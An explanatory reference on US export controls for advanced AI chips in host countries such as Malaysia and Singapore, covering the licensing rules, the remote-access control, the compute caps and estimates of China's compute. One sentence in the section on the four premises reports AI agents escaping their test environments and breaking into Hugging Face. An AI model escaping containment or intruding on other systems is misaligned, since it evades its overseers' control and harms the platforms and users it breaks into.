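# US restrictions on AI chips in countries near China: the reasoning, the rules and the trade-offs

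## Background: AI chips, export licences and third countries

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and, since 2023, to a growing set of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began restricting sales to China in October 2022. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS now requires a licence for most advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips going to any data center in the world that supplies Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power over a network.

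None of the five countries is a US adversary. They matter to the policy as host countries, which are third countries (neither the United States nor China) that have data centers with US-controlled chips. A Chinese company might obtain the chips from a host country or rent them remotely.

### What the chips do

An advanced AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large grids of numbers, doing many thousands of multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from video game chips, and the Californian company Nvidia designs most of them. Its H100, which came out in 2022 and now has faster successors, performs roughly a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, perhaps a thousand times as many as a laptop's main processor. BIS decides which chips to restrict based on their performance, measured mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies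 a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations.

Training a large model means passing very large amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, which is normal for this work, would need about 3,000 years to do this. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, and that many running at the same speed would take about ten weeks. The chips must exchange results constantly during training, so operators pack them close together and connect them with very fast links. The processing capacity used to train models and run them afterwards is called compute.

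A customer can use chips in a data center on another continent. The customer uploads code and data, the chips exchange intermediate results inside the data center as they work, and only the output is sent back. A chatbot's answer is a few paragraphs long, and sending it across an ocean adds a fraction of a second. Training a model produces a file of weights. For the Llama model, that file is about 800 gigabytes, which takes eleven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Regulators call it remote access when a customer uses chips without possessing them. In announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said it was acting because cloud computing had grown and customers could increasingly reach American computing power through data centers outside the restricted countries.

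### How US law follows a chip abroad

BIS works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to an item regardless of who holds it, so a chip remains under US jurisdiction after it is exported or resold. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, the regulations cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin "wherever located". They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The set share is usually 25 per cent of the product's value, or 10 per cent for the few destinations under the strictest embargoes, but for some items any controlled US content is enough.

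The regulations distinguish between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport, as BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines it, takes the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or its use within a single foreign country. For example, a distributor in California makes an export when it ships a server full of AI chips to Singapore. The Singaporean buyer makes a reexport when it sells the server to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and the Johor operator makes an in-country transfer when it hands the server to another Malaysian company. Where the rules require a licence for each step, each party needs authorization for its own step, including a seller in Johor who has never dealt with an American.

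Renting computing capacity fits none of the three, because the chips do not move. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. On the firm's reading, US export controls before November 2026 did not stop a data center in Johor from serving a customer in Shenzhen, even though shipping the same chips to that customer would have required a licence. BIS now takes a less permissive view of some of those past arrangements. Another law firm's paper, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the agency's assertions on this point contestable.

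Another difficulty is that many advanced AI chips reach their buyers without entering the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and assemblers in Asia build them into servers that can go straight to Malaysia. BIS extends its controls to these chips through the foreign direct product rule. A "direct product" is the immediate product of using some technology or software, and BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets a two-part test.

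The first part of the test concerns how the manufacturer made the chip. A chip that meets the controlled performance level qualifies if it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as American chip-design software. It also qualifies if it comes from a factory where an essential piece of equipment, wherever it was built, is a direct product of listed US technology. Almost all leading-edge chip factories depend on American tools or tools derived from American technology, so nearly every advanced AI chip in the world meets this part of the test.

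The second part concerns the chip's destination, and BIS has widened it twice. In the version that followed the October 2022 rule, a foreign-made chip came under the EAR only if there was "knowledge" that it was destined for China or Macau. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking. BIS added more countries in 2023 and later extended the destination test to the whole world. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the global licensing scheme of January 2025.

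An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, as BIS notes in Part 734. For example, a TSMC-made chip being shipped to a German company's data center in Germany is subject to the EAR but does not need a licence. Because the EAR's scope is worldwide, BIS can later add a licence requirement for a new country, buyer or use without first having to establish that it has authority over the chip.

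American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in Johor at will, so BIS's leverage over foreign companies comes mostly from its control over supply. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, BIS threatens foreign companies that take part in evasion with temporary export prohibitions and with placement on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that can receive controlled US goods only under special licence requirements. These are serious threats to a data center operator whose business depends on the next generation of Nvidia chips.

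### What a licence applicant faces

BIS can require a licence through a destination-based control or an end-use control. A destination-based control, such as the requirement for Malaysia, depends on which country the chip goes to. An end-use control depends on what the chip will do and for whom, wherever it is. The new restriction on supplying compute to Chinese companies is an end-use control, so it can apply in Germany as well as in Malaysia. BIS also publishes some licence exceptions, which let a company ship without applying for a licence if it meets stated conditions.

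Otherwise the company that wants to move the chip applies to BIS, which consults other departments, among them State and Defense. Its prospects depend heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for that type of case:

- Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse.
- Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. This falls short of a legal ban, but few companies will plan a business around it.
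- Under case-by-case review there is no default answer. BIS weighs the particular buyer, chip and use, and may attach conditions to its approval.

The October 2023 rule shows how much the presumption can affect an applicant's chances. BIS (2023) set a presumption of denial for chips going to China and a presumption of approval for most of the other countries it was adding, except when the company had a Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain). A Saudi firm that wanted chips for Riyadh could therefore expect approval, but a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in the same city could not.

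Applicants can still face demanding conditions under case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants must show that total shipments of a chip model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States for use there. They must also show that production for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users, and that the final recipient screens its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Meeting these conditions does not entitle an applicant to a licence.

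### The country groups

BIS sorts foreign countries into lettered groups, and many of its rules depend on which groups a country is in. A country can belong to several at once. Four entries cover nearly all the groupings used in the chip rules.

| Group | What puts a country there | Role in the chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security concerns | Licence requirement since October 2023 |
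| D:4 | Missile technology concerns | Licence requirement since October 2023 |
| D:5 | A US arms embargo | Strictest treatment, which also follows the country's companies abroad |
| A:5 and A:6 | Closer partnership with the United States | Outside the 2023 extension, even for a country that is also in a D group |

Israel shows why the last row is there. It appears in D:4 but also in A:6, so the 2023 extension passed it by.

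The most important country group is D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Macau is not on the D:5 list, so BIS has to add it by name. The chip rules therefore refer repeatedly to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5". In most discussions of AI chips this phrase effectively means China, although it applies equally to Russian companies.

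BIS treats a firm as belonging to a D:5 country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one, even when the firm's data center is in Singapore. Without this rule, any Chinese company could get around the controls by registering a subsidiary abroad.

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are not in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. For three years after October 2023, a seller could in practice ship advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia without a licence, as long as the seller knew of no prohibited user or use behind the order. BIS had to name the five countries individually to change this.

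### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS imposes licence requirements on advanced AI chips, and on computers that contain them, going to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the requirements to more than 40 further countries by way of groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among them.
- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with caps on how much compute many countries may import. Companies have until 15 May to comply with most of it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explained to traders at the time.
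- May 2025: Under the Trump administration BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and from allied governments. The text stays on the books.
- January 2026: BIS begins to review licence applications for some chips to China and Macau case by case.
- November 2026: BIS adds the licence requirement for the five countries and the control on remote access, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

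Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider control in this sequence, though it has moved "in fits and starts". In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell certain chips to China directly, but in November it made it harder for Chinese companies to use such chips in third countries. The two steps are consistent if the aim is to require a US licence for every large supply of compute to China. BIS can still amend the November measure, an interim final rule that took effect at once, and is collecting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

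### "Super Intelligence" in the 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule uses the term "advanced SI semiconductors", with SI, short for "Super Intelligence", replacing the "AI" of earlier rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use the new term in their official documents. For now only the name has changed, because the order keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and leaves earlier regulations as they were, according to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

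Outside government, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). BIS uses the word for ordinary AI, so the licence requirements for "SI" chips apply whether or not anyone has built such an intellect.

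## The argument for restricting chips outside China

The case for restricting chips in countries such as Malaysia starts from what Chinese organizations might do with them. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI has military and intelligence uses that could harm the United States and its allies.
2. Building and running advanced AI takes compute on a large scale.
3. China makes too few advanced chips to supply that compute itself.
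4. Chinese organizations can buy or rent chips in third countries, which partly undoes the denial of direct sales.

Supporters conclude that the United States should also restrict chips in third countries, at least those that Chinese buyers can most easily reach. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject this conclusion, for instance because they think Chinese buyers get little through these countries, or that the restrictions would do too much harm to American companies and allies.

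### The four premises

In the November 2026 rule, BIS warns that countries of concern could use advanced AI to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons". It also warns of cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". This list is longer than in October 2023, when BIS said it aimed to limit China's access to technologies for modernizing its military.

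The cyber items are the easiest to believe today. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, describes how OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government could order similar break-ins.

Most of the Chinese companies that the controls affect are commercial, and most of what they do with chips has nothing to do with weapons. The reason to restrict them anyway is that a trained model is a file, so a lab that trains one for office work can give the same weights to the army without any American official seeing it. BIS does exempt commercial recommender systems, which pick what an online shopper or social media user sees next, because it considers them less of a threat.

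The second premise applies to both training and use. Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that developers with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Deployment matters for the harms on BIS's list because every running copy of a model takes up chips. To run ten thousand copies that search foreign networks for flaws, an intelligence agency would need roughly ten thousand times the compute of one copy. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, called compute the "single most important input to winning" the AI race at a congressional hearing reported in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

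Several estimates bear on the third premise, and most put China far behind. Huawei is the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Its manufacturer, SMIC, still uses an older production process (7 nanometres), because the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) compared Huawei with Nvidia using assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would provide only 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, that Huawei will produce about 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

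SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, rates Chinese factories more highly. It expects SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC gave all of this capacity to Huawei, SemiAnalysis estimates, SMIC could make tens of millions of compute dies a year. A compute die does an AI chip's arithmetic, but the finished chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese manufacturers probably cannot yet make in sufficient quantity. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. If Chinese memory makers catch up, that will weaken the third premise and therefore the case for policing data centers in Malaysia.

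On the fourth premise, BIS calls its control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to receive the chips. BIS said in its press release that it wanted to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment. The American AI company Anthropic supports closing such routes and warns of an authoritarian victory in AI "on the back of American compute". Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

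### Four sources of Chinese compute

Chinese organizations can buy Chinese chips, import foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips abroad. The analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated the computing power from each source separately in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same processing power.

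| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Where a host country enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Hardly at all |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Hardly at all |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Often the declared destination, before the chips move on to China |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | The chips stay there and Chinese customers use them remotely |
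| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Smuggled and rented chips together make up just over half of the total. They are the two sources that a rule on Malaysia or Singapore can reach, but Zakaria is least certain about them. For smuggling alone, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000, which is higher than Zakaria's. The total looks somewhat firmer, because a second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, also arrived at about 2.8 million by working out how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. Zakaria and Corvino compared their estimates only after finishing them.

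The table slightly understates how useful the legal imports are for serving chatbots, because the H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. The H20 makes up almost half of those imports. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market with only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Running a finished model depends heavily on that bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for this.

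Zakaria also doubts that Chinese labs can train large models on the rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the delay matters little if the whole training run stays inside one foreign data center.

Chinese chip designers can also have their chips made at factories in third countries. BIS tightened the rules on that route in November 2026 as well.

### How the leak grows with the host country

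The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. It gives the compute that reaches Chinese users through one host country:

leaked compute = capacity in the host country × (share diverted + share rented to Chinese firms)

Diversion here means moving a chip from its declared buyer or country to a forbidden one. Exposure to China, such as through trade routes, Chinese-owned companies and Chinese tenants, raises both shares. Strong local controls, such as inspections and customer checks, lower them.

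Suppose a country has 50,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers divert 4 per cent of them and operators rent 16 per cent to Chinese firms, the leak is a fifth of the capacity, or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Capacity | Share diverted | Share rented | Leaked compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4% | 16% | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | 4% | 16% | 100,000 |
| 500,000 | 4% | 0% | 20,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 10,000 |

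If capacity grows tenfold and the shares stay the same, the leak grows tenfold too. To hold it at 10,000, a government would have to cut the combined share from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Ending all rental to Chinese firms would not be enough, because diversion alone would still account for 20,000.

Local controls would have to improve a great deal to achieve this. Suppose Chinese buyers and tenants would take 25 per cent of the capacity without controls. Controls that block a fifth of that demand leave them with the 20 per cent in the example. To reduce their share to 2 per cent, the controls would have to block 92 per cent of the demand. If exposure also rises, so that they would otherwise take 40 per cent of the capacity, the controls would have to block 95 per cent of the demand.

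In the model, capacity and the two shares are independent, but in practice they are related. Zakaria's largest uncertainty about rented compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Capacity and the rented share both rise when an operator builds for a Chinese tenant, but if an American company builds a Malaysian data center for its own customers around the world, capacity rises and the share falls. Strict controls can also reduce capacity if operators decide not to build without Chinese tenants.

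It is a strong assumption that Chinese firms' share of the chips would stay constant as more are installed, because Chinese demand is limited. In written testimony for a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), Chan noted that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Chinese firms can afford to rent only a limited number of chips in a country, installing more there adds little to the computing power they obtain.

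Adding the two shares also hides the fact that an operator can cut off a tenant at short notice, whereas a diverted chip is gone for good. A model of one country also leaves out its neighbours. A Chinese firm that loses its Malaysian supplier may find one in Indonesia, which would shrink Malaysia's leak without reducing China's compute.

Finally, the leak's size relative to American compute may matter more than its absolute size. If the leak grows from 10,000 chips to 100,000 while American compute also grows tenfold, it remains the same fraction of the American total. A policymaker who cares about keeping a lead can tolerate this, but one who fears a particular use, such as a large hacking campaign, cannot, because the compute needed for the campaign does not depend on how much America has.

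### Does compute decide the outcome?

Chinese labs have come close to the frontier with far less compute than American ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a prominent example. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the US leads by six to nine months and has roughly seven times as much compute. Parrack estimates a lead of a few months and nine times as much compute. If compute alone decided who led, a gap that size would probably produce a lead of more than a few months.

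Research does not speed up in proportion to compute. A lab with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

Following is also easier than leading, because a lab can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Parrack warns that China could erase much of the American lead overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithmic secrets. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), an analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware, says Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, and cites a crackdown on distillation as well as export controls.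 If the lag grows over the next year, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

Chan, who puts the Chinese lag at several months or more, attributes Chinese labs' compute shortage to limited capital as well as US controls. Some of these labs would be short of chips even if Nvidia could sell to them freely. The shortage has also changed what Chinese developers work on. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as competing on other kinds of progress, because of both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. A ranking of the best models may therefore miss part of their work.

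Zakaria estimates that about two thirds of China's compute consists of chips that Chinese users imported legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. Strong Chinese models therefore do not show what Chinese labs could do without American technology. They may equally be evidence that the controls leak or that compute does not matter.

The gap in compute should show up more clearly in how much AI each country can run. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China used half of its compute for research and each American frontier lab used the same amount, the United States would have roughly 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. In a contest between AI hackers and AI defenders, this advantage in numbers could matter more than a few months' difference in model quality.

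The argument's second premise is that compute determines how quickly a country's AI advances and at what scale, though a lab with much less compute can still reach a given capability some months later.

Controls on third countries can delay China's access to an AI capability and limit the scale at which China can use it, but they cannot prevent access permanently. The delay matters more if AI does a growing share of AI research, because the side with more chips can then run more AI researchers.

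The size of the gap depends heavily on what the United States decides to sell to China. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress projected that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips there and nobody smuggled any. The projected advantage fell to less than four times if the United States approved sales of the B30A, a cut-down chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

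### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Washington has not approved the B30A, but in January 2026 it took the smaller step of easing restrictions on the H200, an improved H100 that Nvidia released in 2024. The reasoning dates back at least to July 2025, when the White House AI adviser David Sacks defended renewed sales of the weaker H20. He argued that selling older chips to China could "deprive Huawei" of a bigger share of the market (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). President Trump extended the policy to the H200 in December 2025, and BIS wrote it into the regulations the following month.

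Under the January rule, BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Nvidia's Blackwell flagships are too powerful. Besides the volume limit, the protection of American factory capacity and the screening of remote users, the rule sets these conditions:

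- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order.
- The chips must not serve military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and no prohibited party may use them remotely.
- The applicant must describe the recipient's physical security and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A recipient that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to users whom the applicant has not disclosed, unless BIS authorizes it.
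- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, before it leaves for China.

The testing condition also exposes the chips to a US tariff. Most of them come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. A presidential proclamation puts a 25 per cent tariff on covered chips imported for customers outside the United States, according to the law firm note Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

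The volume limit is half of what the seller ships to American customers. This is looser than it sounds because the seller counts American sales since the model's launch, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States over two years, it could apply to send up to half a million to China at once. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculates that China could acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, over twice what it expects Chinese factories to make in the year. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this is nearly as much compute as Zakaria estimates Chinese firms rent abroad in total.

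Case-by-case review applies only to exports of these chips from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for anyone who reexports the same chips to China from a third country, and for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A cloud company in Shanghai can therefore get case-by-case review for an H200, while its subsidiary in Johor can expect a refusal, even though American officials have a better chance of checking on the chip in Johor.

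This arrangement can be defended only partly. Direct sales pass through one channel in which BIS can count the chips, have them tested and hold the seller to the volume limit. Data centers in Southeast Asia also contain chips newer than the H200, and BIS still presumes it will not license those newer chips for China. But neither point explains why BIS should be less willing to license an H200 for Johor than for Shanghai, since it could have applied the same conditions and volume limit to both.

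The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), which defends the sales, argues that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse, so the American ban gave China what it wanted. ITIF also points out that the H200 belongs to a generation from 2022 and that Nvidia has since released newer generations. Nvidia welcomed the January decision as "a thoughtful balance that is great for America", in a statement quoted in *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026), a commentary in the state-run *Beijing Review*.

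Older chips can still be very useful, however. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) disputed that Huawei's chips were good enough to make sales urgent. CNAS judges the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, and McGuire calls the policy "strategically incoherent" in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. Fedasiuk (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, arguing that the United States should export compute widely, "just not to China".

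The critics have the stronger argument on coherence. A government that wants to limit China's total compute gains little by blocking rented chips in Malaysia if it licenses a similar number for Shanghai. Licensing both routes gives Washington control over the terms, and perhaps some revenue, but does not by itself reduce the total. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described "mixed signals" about American aims as early as February. When BIS issued the November rule, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That is true of Blackwell chips, but companies can sell the H200 to China with a licence.

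So far the conflict has been mostly theoretical, because Beijing did not want the chips. In December 2025 Sacks complained that China was turning them down in favour of its own (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Chinese customs officials told agents in January 2026 that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and that the government told technology firms to halt their orders. Nvidia had licences for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term. China's refusal weakens the hope of winning customers from Huawei, but it also means that the large influx of chips CNAS feared had not arrived. It makes third countries more important to Chinese labs, which can rent chips in Johor without bringing them through Chinese customs.

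## Volume: how compute is measured and capped by country

How much compute leaks through a host country depends partly on how much the country has. In January 2025, BIS tried to limit the compute countries have by capping most countries' imports of advanced AI chips in its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the caps and has now repealed them, but no other US chip rule has gone as far in limiting the volume of chips third countries can import.

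### How to measure a chip

If BIS had capped the number of chips, every faster chip from Nvidia would have loosened the limit. It therefore capped their combined total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The operations per second advertised on a data sheet already include that factor, so a reader can multiply that figure, in trillions, by the bit length.

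The bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. It also uses the chip's speed for "dense" calculations, rather than the "sparse" speed that manufacturers often advertise. The sparse speed is often twice as high, but a chip reaches it only when it can skip zeros arranged in a set pattern.

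An H100 does about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many 16-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

The GPU in Nvidia's newer GB300 systems does about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying 5,000 by 8 gives 40,000, and the 16-bit speed gives the same result. At 4 bits, however, the GPU does about 15,000 trillion, which gives 60,000. The highest value counts, so by this measure one GB300 GPU equals 3.8 H100s.

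The Bureau of Industry and Security applies its strictest controls to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just over that threshold. Because a buyer could combine many smaller chips, the controls also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of silicon. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 would meet that density only if it were no larger than about 270 square millimetres. Chips that met neither threshold did not count towards the caps, however many a country bought.

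The standard cap for a country was 790 million TPP. The number of chips that fit under it falls with each generation:

| Chip | Trillion dense operations per second | TPP | Chips under a cap of 790 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 158,300 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 49,900 |
| GB300 GPU (2025) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 13,200 |

A cap on total computing power allows fewer chips as chips get faster, which is mostly the intent. By the official measure, 13,200 GB300 GPUs do as much arithmetic as 49,900 H100s, so a country that buys the newer chips gets fewer of them but the same computing power. A limit of 50,000 chips of any kind would have allowed almost four times as much computing power with GB300s as with H100s.

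Some of the decline comes from a flaw in the measure, though. Training mostly uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while 4-bit arithmetic is mainly useful for running finished models. At 8 bits, a GB300 GPU has only about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. A country that filled its cap with GB300s would have the 8-bit capacity of about 33,000 H100s, a third less than if it had used H100s. BIS defended the caps mainly by citing the danger of training, so it should have given more weight to the 8-bit figure.

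A fixed total can also become stricter or looser without any change in the chips. BIS expected the leading AI companies to keep enlarging their training runs "by several multiples each year", which makes the same total stricter by comparison. Better training methods loosen it, because they produce a stronger model from the same compute. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

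### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It then sorted countries into three groups and gave each a different way of meeting that requirement.

- The top group was the United States and 18 partners. Six were outside Europe (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve were in it: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland.
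- The bottom group was Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for them.
- The middle group was everyone else, from Poland, Switzerland and Israel to India, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Brazil.

BIS gave two criteria for the top group. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies.

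A company with both its headquarters and its data center in the top group could use a licence exception. To do so, it signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders, and not to rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send this certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents. A Malaysian company's data center in Germany did not qualify for the exception, because the company's headquarters was outside the top group.

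### The national cap and the small-order exception

Each country in the middle group could receive a total of 790 million TPP under licence from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100-equivalents. BIS would presume approval until a country reached this cap and then refuse further applications. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting.

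BIS required a purchase order with every application and usually limited licences to one year, which made it hard for a seller to reserve part of a country's cap for customers it had not found yet. BIS also planned to publish a running total for each country.

A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100 per cent, to about 99,800 H100-equivalents. To do so, it had to assure Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. No country had qualified for the increase when the rule came out.

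Small orders needed no licence. A seller could ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents, to any one buyer. The buyer had to be outside the bottom group and have no parent company from China or another D:5 country. The seller had to ship without a distributor and report to BIS. BIS treated a parent company and all its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a company could not increase its allowance by registering new subsidiaries.

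With 1,700 H100s, a company would need about 21 months to repeat the training run of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so BIS could reasonably treat one such buyer as harmless. But BIS counted only licensed chips towards the national cap. Ten unrelated companies that each bought the maximum for three years would have brought in 51,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole cap, without using any of it. A smuggler with ten convincing front companies could have done the same.

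### Validated end users

Operators that wanted more could apply to become validated end users, companies that BIS checks in advance and allows to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule later split it into a universal and a national version.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the top group, such as the large American cloud companies. With one authorization they could build anywhere outside the bottom group, as long as they kept to certain shares of all the AI computing power they owned:

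- They could place at most 25 per cent outside the top group.
- They could place at most 7 per cent in any one country outside the top group.
- American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

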